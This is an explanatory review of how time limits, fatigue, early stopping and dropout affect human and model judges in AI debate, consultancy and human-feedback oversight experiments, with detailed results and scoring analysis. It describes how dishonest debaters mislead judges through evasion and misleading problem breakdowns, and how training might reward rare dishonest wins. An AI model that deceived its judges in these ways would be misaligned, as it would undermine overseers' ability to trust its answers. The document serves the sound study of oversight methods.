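# Judge time limits, fatigue and dropout in AI debate and human feedback

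## What judges do in AI oversight and how their time is limited

Scalable oversight research looks for methods that let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. In most of these methods, a person or a weaker AI model acts as the judge, reading answers or arguments and giving a verdict. Developers use the verdicts to train the system or to decide whether to trust its output. A verdict is less useful if the judge ran out of time, attention or patience before reaching the part that mattered.

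*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which an AI agent carries out a quantitative social science project and delivers a paper with its code. The project involves many small decisions, and nobody thought to write down some of the rules, such as not calculating hundreds of subgroup statistics and then reporting the most surprising. Even an expert would find it very hard to judge all of this work by reading it.

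A small example helps explain the main methods. A judge must choose between two answers to a question about a long science-fiction story they have not read. One such question, from *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), is what showed the humility of Si Pond, a space pilot. One answer is that Pond did not realise he would be a celebrity at a bar called the Kudos Room. The other is his quaint behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The first answer is correct, but the judge cannot know that without help.

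In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), judges score or rank a model's outputs. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those judgments, then train the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea to 2011 work on learning from preferences between pairs of behaviours. They consider a key reason the method is practical to be that people need not be present all the time. Because the reward model replaces the judges for most outputs, each judgment, careful or hasty, affects the scores of many outputs that no person reads. If judges cannot tell which answer is true, training favours the one that sounds more convincing.

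Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, designed a deliberately bad version of this situation, called consultancy. A single expert who has read the story is randomly assigned to argue for either the right answer or a wrong one. The judge can ask questions, but nobody contradicts the expert. An expert arguing for the banquet answer could quote Pond's lack of interest in the watch without mentioning how startled he was when a woman in the bar recognised him.

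In debate, two experts defend opposing answers before the judge, and each can attack the other's evidence. The writer who argued for the banquet in Parrish and colleagues' dataset quoted a line saying that Pond "would have preferred something a bit more tangible" than a watch, to suggest that he did not care about prestige. In a debate, the other side could reply that wanting a better reward hardly shows humility. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also test open versions, in which the consultant or one of the debaters chooses which answer to defend. They compare all the setups with direct answering, in which the judge gets no help.

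### The 2018 debate proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a safety method in *AI safety via debate*. In their game, two AI agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human then decides which agent gave the most true and useful information, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. Neither agent has to lie, since both may give the same answer. Later experiments mostly assign the sides, so one debater always defends a wrong answer. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, an agent training to win should learn to tell the truth. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

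An example from Irving and colleagues shows why the judge needs to stay to the end. Asked where the judge should go on vacation, Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who leaves after Alice's objection picks Alaska because of a problem that Bob could have answered in one sentence. Irving and colleagues therefore end the debate when one agent resigns, believing that no further statement would change the human's mind, rather than when the human feels able to decide.

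The theoretical case for debate rests on an analogy with computational complexity. It models the human judge as an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. If one agent offers evidence x, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that some evidence exists that H would accept. Adding an opponent changes the form to ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), so the first agent needs a claim x that H would accept whatever the opponent's reply y. If the number of turns can also grow polynomially, perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Researchers believe that this class is far larger than what H could decide alone.

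Counting primes shows how debate can let a judge check a large claim with little work. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are among the first billion or so numbers, and how many of them lie in the lower half. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. They keep halving the disputed range until, after about thirty rounds, a single number remains. The judge only has to do some subtraction and test whether that number is prime. A judge who left halfway would not have tested any number, and would have only Alice's and Bob's conflicting claims to go on.

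Irving and colleagues ran one preliminary experiment, which involved no people. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed, taking turns to reveal pixels to an image classifier that acted as judge. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% (on randomly chosen pixels) to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The dishonest program had to commit to its false digit in advance; without that rule, accuracy was only 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. This is decent evidence that an opponent can help a judge decide accurately from limited information. The experiment did not test patience, because the classifier processed every pixel it received.

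Whether people could follow a long debate remained an open question. A judge might lose track of the argument and follow only a few statements at a time, and Irving and colleagues concede that the number of statements has to stay reasonably low. They also propose testing the method by asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If every new statement still changes the judge's opinion at the end of the debate, the method is not working.

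### The QuALITY reading task

The question about Pond uses a text from QuALITY, a dataset used in several of the main debate experiments. *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) contains 6,737 multiple-choice questions about English texts, mostly science-fiction stories, that average some 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Writers read the whole text before they wrote the questions. For each question, five timed readers read the question first, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to choose an answer. Three or five others read the text with no time limit. The hard subset holds the 3,360 questions that most of the timed readers got wrong and that readers without a limit could answer. When Pang and colleagues gave a sample of the questions to new readers without a timer, the majority answer was right on 89.1% of the hard questions and 97.0% of the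 easy ones.

For debates, Michael and colleagues narrowed the hard subset further, to questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. They kept only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and hid the story from the judge. Debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software verified as genuine, up to about 1.8% of an average story per round. General knowledge is little help because the stories are fiction. In 91% of the debates, the judge's starting credence (the probability they gave to an answer being correct) was between 45% and 55%.

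QuALITY suits research on limited time because lack of time makes its questions hard. Untimed readers needed about an hour to read a text and answer all twenty of its questions. But results are harder to generalize because the questions were selected as ones that hurried readers tend to get wrong, so accuracy under time pressure is probably lower than on ordinary questions. Also, the debaters' only sure advantage is that they have seen the text, whereas an advanced AI system might also reason better than its judge.

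### Four kinds of limit

Researchers have restricted judges in quite different ways, and a result under one kind of limit need not hold under another.

Experimenters can limit a judge's time or the amount of material. Parrish and colleagues let judges take as long as they liked to read the question, then gave them 90 seconds with the story, the arguments and supporting excerpts, and another 30 seconds to choose an answer. Median times ranged from 54 to 69 seconds, depending on what judges were shown, so most finished with time to spare. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) instead fixed the amount of material at three rounds and 900 words.

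Michael and colleagues let judges decide when to end a debate but took a small amount off their score for each extra round. This gave judges a reason to stop once another round seemed unlikely to be worth the penalty.

Theorists more often cap the number of checks. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to decide a debate correctly. The transcript can be far longer, because only the bits the judge inspects count. Their stated motive is that human time is expensive.

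The judge's patience is also a limit, though an unwritten one. It varies between people and cases, and an experimenter learns where it lay only when the judge gives a verdict. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this limit among people who supervise AI agents at work. The agent repeatedly asks for permission, and after a while the user stops paying close attention to what they approve. Judges can also run out of patience under any of the formal limits. Some of those who finished before Parrish and colleagues' timer ran out may have been confident and others bored, and completion times alone don't show which.

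### Early stopping, fatigue and attrition

Judges with limited time fail in three ways that are easy to confuse, because in each case the data contain less careful judgment than the designer planned.

Early stopping happens within a single case, when the judge gives a verdict before hearing or checking arguments that could have changed it. It would show up in the data as wrong verdicts given after very few rounds, or right after the judge's credence swung from one answer to the other. Michael and colleagues found both patterns in the debates that judges got wrong. The judge had decided after a single round in 25% of these debates, and immediately after a change of mind in 8%. Some questions are easy, so a short case does not always mean the judge stopped too early. Researchers can check by letting the debate continue, or by showing a fuller version to someone else, and seeing whether the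 verdict changes.

Fatigue is a change over a session or a series of sessions, caused by the work already done. Seeing it requires the order and timing of each person's judgments, which a table of average accuracy leaves out. Mitchell and colleagues list several signs to monitor:

- review time falls while the approval rate stays the same, or fails to rise as the work gets more complex
- the reviewer disagrees with the system less and less often
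- the reviewer no longer asks for more information when the stakes go up
- the reviewer misses errors that someone has planted on purpose

These are proposals for monitoring, and most of the signs also have an innocent explanation, such as people getting faster with practice. In Parrish and colleagues' experiment, accuracy rose by about four percentage points between a judge's first ten tasks and last ten, the opposite of what fatigue would produce. Planted errors are the most useful item on the list, because a practised judge should work faster and still catch them.

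Attrition is the loss of judgments because judges abandon a case or leave the pool. It can show up as cases opened but never finished, or as large differences in how many tasks people complete. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an experiment on claims about COVID-19, participants completed an average of 6.6 consultancy tasks and 8.8 debate tasks after quality filtering. People might have given up on consultancy sooner, but filtering or recruitment could equally explain the gap. Settling the question would require a record of every case that judges started, which a dataset of finished judgments lacks.

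### Why models often sit in for human judges

Human verdicts are slow and expensive, so many debate experiments use no human judges. Irving and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2018 and proposed training models to predict the human's verdict and decide most debates. Kenton and colleagues used weaker language models as judges to save money and time. Their study covered nine tasks and made about five million model calls, too many to run with human judges. Khan and colleagues recruited human judges and needed more than a thousand hours of their time for a much narrower set of questions.

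Model judges were less accurate than human judges in that study, reaching 76% in debate and 54% in consultancy, compared with 88% and 78% for humans. The models also favoured longer arguments and a particular position in the transcript, which Khan and colleagues countered by limiting the debaters' words and swapping their order. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models trained mostly to answer questions directly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point to two human biases, the tendency to assume that a machine is right and the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

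Model judges can behave in ways that would look like fatigue in a person. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate with a critic on code and logic problems, using five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. Debate beat consultancy in three pairings. In the other two, the judges verified the answer far less often once a critic had spoken, and summarised the critic's opinion instead of testing it. This came from how these models handled a second speaker in the transcript, not from fatigue. The study also had something like attrition, since it dropped questions on which a model kept exceeding its provider's output limit, less than 5% of any dataset.

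The theoretical work goes further and leaves the person out of the model. Li and colleagues represent human judgment as an oracle, a function that returns a fixed yes or no to any question, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues model the judge as a deterministic machine. In both models, a question gets the same answer whether it comes first or thousandth. Suppose a theorem guarantees the right verdict after twenty checks. Someone who judges sixty cases in a day must make 1,200 checks, and the guarantee assumes that the last hundred are as reliable as the first hundred.

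## Debate experiments with a fixed time limit

The most direct way to study a judge with limited time is to set a time limit and count the correct verdicts. Researchers have tried limits from one to ten minutes, mostly with disappointing results. Later experiments without a time limit had better results, but they differed in so many other ways that the extra time may explain little of the improvement.

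### OpenAI's ten-minute target

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI ran debates with people in every role. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a first plan that relied on large numbers of quick judgments. Two debaters would exchange statements of up to 350 characters, and many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, would read the transcript and pick an answer. The team would compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines. In the easier one, judges answered before seeing any information. In the harder one, they first read a single explanation defending either the correct answer or an incorrect one.

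Even when the team screened for smart workers, they tried to complete the tasks as fast as possible. The team then moved to better judges, who could question the debaters. These judges were very capable and motivated and spent about an hour, but the debates still did not work reliably. This comes from the team's working experience, without a controlled comparison between an hour and a shorter time, but it is some evidence that more time alone is not enough.

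The debaters' behaviour helps explain how an hour of debate could be wasted. In a debate about melting ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater avoided answering by pretending not to understand and asking another question. Judges struggled to keep track of which objections still needed an answer. In many debates, both debaters ended up repeating slightly different versions of their most compelling point. Dishonest debaters also did well by breaking the problem down in a misleading way, so that each later claim could be true and still lead to the wrong answer. A judge who accepts a misleading breakdown early on may spend the rest of the hour reasoning from it.

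Barnes and colleagues then aimed for judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time, taking at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems, such as whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team became convinced that its free-text debates would not reach the target, so it rewrote the rules to narrow each debate to a single disputed claim and add cross-examination, which took place outside the main transcript and so used none of the judge's time. Because the ten-minute limit was a requirement for the method to meet, the work doesn't show whether a limit of five or twenty minutes would have changed any verdicts.

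### Ninety seconds with the story

Parrish and colleagues ran the kind of experiment that the OpenAI team had abandoned, using the QuALITY stories and a 90-second limit. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for one of two answers to each question. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long, with one to three excerpts of up to 250 characters each. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, whether or not it was correct.

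The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, and three of them judged each question. They worked under three conditions:

- the story alone
- the story and both writers' excerpts, with a click on an excerpt taking the judge to its place in the story
- the story, the excerpts and the arguments

Each worker went through the conditions in a random, balanced order and never saw the same question twice. Accuracy was lowest with the story alone and highest with the story and excerpts. Adding the arguments to the excerpts did not improve accuracy. The same conditions ranked highest and lowest whether Parrish and colleagues counted the questions that all three workers got right or those that at least two did.

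The median times were 69 seconds with the story alone, 54 with excerpts, and 57 with excerpts and arguments. The two arguments added as many as 1,000 characters, which most people would need more than half a minute to read, but the median with arguments was only three seconds longer than with excerpts alone. Many workers must have skipped the arguments, skimmed them, or read them instead of looking at the story. In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, those who said they read the excerpts were significantly more accurate than those who did not. Reading the arguments made no significant difference, and a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted them.

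Workers had little financial reason to slow down. Each task paid 15 cents, plus 40 cents for a correct answer, so someone who guessed would make 35 cents on average and someone who was right 65% of the time would make 41 cents. Spending a minute or so reading therefore earned only six cents more. Parrish and colleagues kept the base pay low to discourage guessing and included trials to catch inattention, but a fast worker could still earn more per hour than a careful one.

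A pilot with a smaller pool of judges, five per question, tested limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds in different rounds. Accuracy was nearly the same at all three limits, and slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90. In the main experiment, workers who took longer on average were no more accurate. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that two minutes may still be too short, and that people may have rushed as much as they did with one. The stories were about 5,000 words long, so at an ordinary reading speed a judge could read a twentieth of a story in one minute and a tenth in two. The pilot provides good evidence that an extra minute makes little difference on this task, but almost none about the effect of an extra half-hour.

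Workers' four-point gain with practice appeared in every condition, including those without arguments, so they were probably getting used to the format or finding a moderately effective trick rather than learning to judge debates. They also saw the correct answer after every task, which most oversight judges would not. Practice and feedback could have hidden some fatigue.

### Five minutes and the option to abstain

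One explanation for the null result was that the two writers never answered each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* by hiring writers to rebut the existing arguments. The researchers also gave judges more time and chose them more carefully.

Thirty-two freelancers took part in a pilot. They judged each question after reading the opening material and again after the second round, both times with no time limit and no access to the story. They then judged it a third time, with up to five minutes to look at the story. Parrish and colleagues kept the 16 who did best on this third judgment. These judges had taken a median of 73 seconds over the first judgment, 56 over the second and 117 over the third. A quarter of their first judgments took more than 101 seconds, and a quarter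 of their third judgments took more than 195. These two figures add up to almost five minutes, which became the limit for each judgment in the main experiment. Few judges can have felt much time pressure with a limit this long.

Judges answered on a seven-point scale whose middle point meant abstaining. At first, the rewards made answering worthwhile for judges who were at least 60% sure. Judges were more confident than expected, so the researchers raised the threshold to 75% and reminded everyone that abstaining was far better than being wrong. The table gives the percentages of correct verdicts, incorrect verdicts and abstentions, in that order.

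| What judges saw besides the story | Answer if at least | First judgment | After the second round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Excerpts | 60% sure | 74.8 / 17.1 / 8.0 | 74.8 / 17.5 / 7.7 |
| Excerpts and arguments | 60% sure | 72.8 / 20.4 / 6.8 | 72.2 / 20.7 / 7.1 |
| Excerpts | 75% sure | 63.3 / 13.7 / 23.0 | 66.7 / 13.7 / 19.6 |
| Excerpts and arguments | 75% sure | 60.6 / 13.3 / 26.1 | 64.7 / 13.3 / 22.0 |

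Neither the arguments nor the rebuttals helped the judges. At the lower threshold, judges who read arguments were wrong slightly more often, and confidently wrong more often, though the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. After excluding abstentions, Parrish and colleagues found no significant effect of arguments, rebuttals or rewards on accuracy.

Abstention reduced the number of wrong verdicts, but it reduced the number of correct ones by more. Among judges who saw only excerpts, the stricter threshold cut wrong first verdicts by 3.4 percentage points and correct ones by 11.5, so they gave up more than three correct answers for every error they avoided. A 75% threshold makes sense when an error is about three times as bad as a correct answer is good, so these judges gained or lost little overall. Judges who read arguments gave up only 1.7 correct answers per error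 avoided. For them, abstaining mostly undid the harm from reading arguments. Of the first verdicts they gave, 82% were correct, up from 78% and level with the judges who saw no arguments. The stricter rewards always came second, so practice may explain part of this.

An abstention also creates a problem for a developer who trains a model on verdicts, because someone else must judge the case or it goes unused. If judges abstain mainly on difficult cases, the remaining data will contain the least information about the questions where supervision matters most.

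### Better results without a clock

Khan and colleagues got much better results with the same collection of stories. Their human judges were right 88% of the time in debate, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question. The researchers describe no time limit. They gave each judge 47 test questions over four weeks and collected 953 judgments in this phase. Across the whole project, judges spent a thousand-odd hours making 6,476 judgments, an average of at least nine minutes each. That includes writing an explanation for every verdict and, in interactive versions, waiting up to a minute for the models to produce the next round. The average is about six times as long as Mechanical Turk workers had with the story, and close to the OpenAI team's ten minutes.

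These judges were also recruited and paid differently. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people through a referral-based platform, trained them for a week on easier questions with feedback, and kept the 21 who agreed best with the others and wrote the best explanations. They earned $35 an hour, so reading slowly did not reduce their pay. Of the 16 who answered a survey, none said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% said they would have found more than three rounds useful.

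Even so, judges sometimes misread something or missed key evidence. Khan and colleagues read the transcript and the judge's explanation for every wrong verdict, and found that such mistakes contributed to 25% of them. Poor choice of quotations by the honest debater contributed to 67%. Wrong verdicts often had more than one cause. More time might reduce judges' mistakes, but it cannot make up for poor quotations if the judge never sees the passage that would settle the question.

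Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules, instead of giving them a reading task. In the debate group, 92 judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, as 19 switched to the correct statement and four switched away from it. Among 80 people who went through a consultancy instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

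Carro and colleagues didn't set a limit on reading time either. Instead, they limited the debaters to three turns of 100 words each to hold people's attention. They also excluded participants who failed an attention check or finished quickly, so the results leave out the kind of judge who had frustrated the OpenAI team.

This is weaker evidence for debate than the 88% above. The judges started below 50% because about half of them held a false belief about the general topic, which left a lot of room to improve. Accuracy in that half rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, still below the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy among the rest rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. After reading, the debate group was about nine points ahead of the consultancy group, but chance could easily produce a gap that large with groups of this size.

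The four experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect a judge:

| Experiment | Time per verdict | Exchange between debaters | Access to a source text | Judges | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 90 seconds | None | Whole story while the clock ran | 194 online workers, paid per task | No gain from arguments |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 5 minutes | One round of rebuttals | Whole story while the clock ran | Best 16 of 32 freelancers | No gain from arguments or rebuttals |
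| Khan and colleagues | No stated limit; about nine minutes or more on average | Three rounds | Verified quotations only | 21 of 30 recruits, paid by the hour | 88% in debate, 78% in consultancy |
| Carro and colleagues | No stated limit | Three rounds | None | 92 online participants, without the hastiest | From 41.3% to 57.6% |

The most important difference may be what the researchers compared debate with. In the two-turn experiment, judges answered correctly about 75% of the time with only the story and the excerpts, and the researchers tested whether adding arguments would help. Khan and colleagues hid the story from judges and tested whether two opposing debaters helped more than one consultant. Debate could easily be better than a consultant and still add nothing to a good set of excerpts. A further test suggests this, because a model acting as judge was much more accurate with quotations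 alone than with quotations and arguments together, the same pattern the Mechanical Turk workers had shown. The human judges were not tested with quotations alone, but 81% of those surveyed said they relied mostly on the quotations.

Rebuttals might also explain the difference. The first experiment had none, which could account for its null result, but the second included one round and also found no effect. One round may be too few, or judges who can open the story may have less need for a debater to point out what the other side left out. The later debaters were also language models rather than freelance writers, and Khan and colleagues had each model write 16 candidate arguments and submit the most persuasive.

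To measure the effect of time limits, researchers would need to assign them at random within one set of debates and one pool of judges. The pilot with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds comes closest, but it covers only a small part of the range. So far, results tend to be better when judges are careful and have a few minutes to read, but it isn't known how much each factor contributes.

Confidence was more useful for deciding which verdicts to discard in the experiments without a time limit. When Khan and colleagues discarded debate verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. Carro and colleagues pooled several groups of debate judges and kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts remained. Both teams applied the cut-off after the judges had given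 their verdicts, and judges who know that abstaining is rewarded might report their confidence differently.

### Many short judgments or a few long ones

Ten hours of judging yields 400 verdicts at 90 seconds each, or 60 at ten minutes each. The better choice depends partly on whether the aim is to decide particular cases correctly or to test whether an oversight method works.

For deciding cases, the argument for many short judgments is that errors can cancel out. Suppose three judges are each right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are, or if exactly two are:

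p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With *p* = 0.7, this comes to 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784. If three judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. With nine such judges, it would be right 90% of the time.

A shared time limit can break the assumption of independence. Suppose that in one case out of five, the decisive flaw comes too late in the argument for any judge to reach in time, so they all pick the wrong answer. In the other four, each judge is independently right 87.5% of the time. Individual accuracy is still 70%, but a majority vote of three judges is now right only 76.6% of the time, and adding more judges can't raise that above 80%. Using one judge who has time to reach the flaw would improve accuracy more than adding votes.

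Hurried readers' errors may not cancel out in a vote. Most timed readers got each of the hard questions in QuALITY wrong, so a majority vote among them would fail on every one, while readers without a timer did well. Some questions will have landed in the hard set through bad luck, which exaggerates the contrast.

Combining votes did help when judges had time. Khan and colleagues combined several judges' verdicts on the same question, weighting them by confidence, and accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. But each judge had read a different, newly generated debate, so pooling also evened out differences in how well the debaters performed. The researchers leave open whether this mattered more than combining the judges' opinions. If all the judges read the same weak transcript, the gain would probably be smaller.

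Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes by confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. Most of the rise after the debate came from reading it. In the three experiments that supplied the votes, individuals were right about 59% of the time after the debate. For that accuracy, the formula above, which assumes independent errors, gives a majority accuracy of 63%. This is close to the observed 62.5%, but with only 72 groups the match could be a coincidence.

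More time with a case did not always help. In one of these experiments, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100. The discussion gave them other people's opinions but no new evidence. The danger of shared errors is clearer with model judges. When Carro and colleagues gave two out of three copies of the same model a false belief about the topic, the majority was right in 12% of cases, both before and after the debate.

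Barnes and colleagues argue for using a few deeply engaged judges when the aim is to test a method. In theory, an honest debater can always steer the debate to the flaw in the other side's argument. If that works, honesty should win almost every time, and a small statistical edge over a baseline would be a sign that something is wrong. Barnes and colleagues also wanted questions that the experimenters understood well enough to see which claims were true and how they supported one another. Experimenters who can follow a debate this closely can see how a judge was misled, which they couldn't learn from a table of quick verdicts.

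Testing a method against a high bar also takes less time than measuring a small improvement. A method that is right 70% of the time would get 18 or more out of 20 debates right less than 4% of the time, so 20 debates, or a little over three hours at ten minutes each, are usually enough to show that it falls short. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 75% at the usual level of significance, an experiment needs around 1,250 independent judgments in each condition. That takes 31 hours per condition at 90 seconds each and 208 hours at ten minutes each. Experimenters measuring small improvements will therefore be tempted to keep each judgment short, and their results may then mostly show how people judge in a hurry.

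There are still good reasons to want large samples. Showing that judges meet a high standard of accuracy takes more evidence than showing that they fall short. Even 20 correct verdicts out of 20 are compatible with a true accuracy of 87%. A few very capable judges may not resemble the people who would do the work at scale, and the experimenters' sense that honesty is winning could be wrong. Without a baseline, 90% accuracy might only mean that the questions were easy. Rare failures are a particular worry because a model in training can learn to repeat whatever wins. A dishonest strategy that succeeds in 2% of debates has about a two-in-three chance of never succeeding in a sample of 20.

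Barnes and colleagues planned to use the two approaches in sequence. They would first refine the rules with a small internal group until debates were reliably going well, then try to make the rules fail using more debates, harder questions, outside attackers and a bounty. This order avoids collecting thousands of judgments on a method that twenty could have ruled out. It also reserves the large sample for the stage where failures should be rare. The second stage is expensive if the judges are to keep reading carefully. At the $35 an hour that Khan and colleagues paid, a thousand hours of judging costs $35,000.

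## When the judge decides how long to listen

A fixed limit gives an easy question as much time as a hard one. The alternative is to let the debaters or the judge decide when the debate has gone on long enough. In their pilot, Michael and colleagues let the two debaters end a debate by agreement. These debates often ended too early, because the honest debater overestimated how convincing the argument was to someone who had not read the story. The researchers then let the judge decide instead, with a small penalty for each extra round.

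### A score that charges for each extra round

In each round the judge reads the new speeches, writes questions or comments, and states a credence in each answer, which the debaters can see. The judge then ends the debate or asks for another round. The final score is

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the judge's final credence in the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. The best possible score is zero. Leaving the penalty aside, a judge who ends at 50% scores −1. Ending at 90% scores −0.15 if the judge favours the right answer and −3.32 if not. A wrong verdict at 99% scores −6.64.

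These steep losses make honesty the best policy. Suppose a judge is 70% sure of an answer. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of

0.7 × log₂(0.7) + 0.3 × log₂(0.3) = −0.88

Reporting 90% would lower this to −1.10, and reporting 99% would lower it to −2.00. Michael and colleagues prove that misreporting lowers the expected score whatever the judge believes. The expected loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the belief and the report, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero only when the two match. The length penalty does not change this, because the penalty for earlier rounds is already fixed, whatever credence the judge now reports.

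The researchers add that judges have no reason to misreport their credences in earlier rounds either. That is less certain, since only the final credence counts towards the score, so a judge could pretend to be undecided to make a debater work harder.

The penalty also keeps the experiment meaningful. If debates could go on forever, the debaters could eventually quote the whole story, and the judge would no longer depend on them. In the debates between people, quotations covered only 3.5% of the story on average.

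Each debater's score is the logarithm of the judge's final credence in that debater's answer, with no deduction for length. With a deduction, a debater who expected to lose would do better by losing quickly, perhaps by making a worse argument on purpose, which would deprive the judge of a real opponent. Debaters still have a reason to be concise, because they know the judge is penalized for every extra round.

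The researchers paid judges by the hour, regardless of score, and ranked people on leaderboards by their average score in each role. A judge who stopped early therefore gained a slightly better score and some free time, but no extra pay.

### When another round is worth its cost

A calibrated judge is one whose credences match their accuracy, so that they are right 90% of the time when they report 90%. If such a judge stops at credence p, the expected score before the penalty is

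p log₂(p) + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At 90%, the score is −0.47. Certainty would raise it to zero, so all further rounds combined can add at most 0.47 bits. (A bit is the information needed to settle a question with two equally likely answers.) Dividing 0.47 by 0.05 gives the largest number of rounds that could be worth hearing.

| Current credence | Most that further rounds can add | Most rounds worth paying for |
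| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 20 |
| 70% | 0.88 bits | 17 |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | 9 |
| 95% | 0.29 bits | 5 |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 1 |

These are upper limits, because most rounds leave the judge with some doubt. A round is worth hearing because it might move the judge's credence in either direction. Michael and colleagues chose a penalty of 0.05 per round after calculating that a rise in credence from 90% to 92% would be enough to offset it, but a calibrated judge who was sure of that rise should report 92% straight away.

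For example, a judge with 90% credence might expect the next round to raise it to 95% eight times out of nine and drop it to 50% the other time. The average is still 90%, as it must be for a calibrated judge. The expected score improves from −0.47 to −0.37. This gain of about 0.10 bits exceeds the penalty of 0.05, so the judge should continue, even though the extra round will usually just confirm what they already thought.

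An overconfident judge gets this calculation wrong. When judges in the human debates were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time. A judge who reports 95% but has an 88% chance of being right would calculate that certainty is worth at most 0.29 bits, or five rounds. Their true expected score is −0.58, so certainty would really be worth 11 rounds. A judge who reports 99% with the same accuracy would calculate that certainty is worth at most one round, when it would really be worth 16.

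More listening could not have removed all of this error. Michael and colleagues estimated from the debaters' feedback that flawed or arguable questions limited accuracy to about 92.5%, even for someone who knew the story. If the 99% judge could at best reach a well-founded credence of 92.5%, further rounds would be worth up to eight penalties instead of 16, which is still far more than the one round the judge would consider.

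When their confidence was below 90%, judges of human debates tended to be underconfident, which would lead them to listen for longer than necessary. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael described Khan and colleagues' human judges, who had trained with feedback beforehand, as reasonably calibrated and at least not overconfident.

The penalty also leaves out the effort of reading and replying, which Michael and colleagues suspect is why judges still stopped too early. If the effort of another round feels as bad as losing 0.2 points, the round feels like a loss of 0.25 points once the penalty is added, and a calibrated judge at 90% would accept at most one round instead of nine. To an observer, this judge would look just like an overconfident one.

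### Results in the four conditions

Nineteen people took part as debaters and judges, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team. In two of the four conditions, the language model GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant, but the judges were always human.

| Condition | Cases | Accuracy | Average rounds | Bits gained per round | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
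| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 0.09 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 0.01 | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 0.00 | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 0.01 | −1.16 |

Judges of human debates were more accurate than judges of human consultancies and needed fewer rounds. The researchers did not assign cases to conditions at random, and they added consultancy and the AI debaters months after the human debates began. The difference in accuracy was only just statistically significant after they controlled for which judges took part.

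Michael and colleagues describe debates as 68% of the length of consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds. But debaters used more of their allowance in each round than consultants did, so the saving in reading time was smaller. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 3,600 characters for a debate and 4,000 for a consultancy, a difference of about a tenth.

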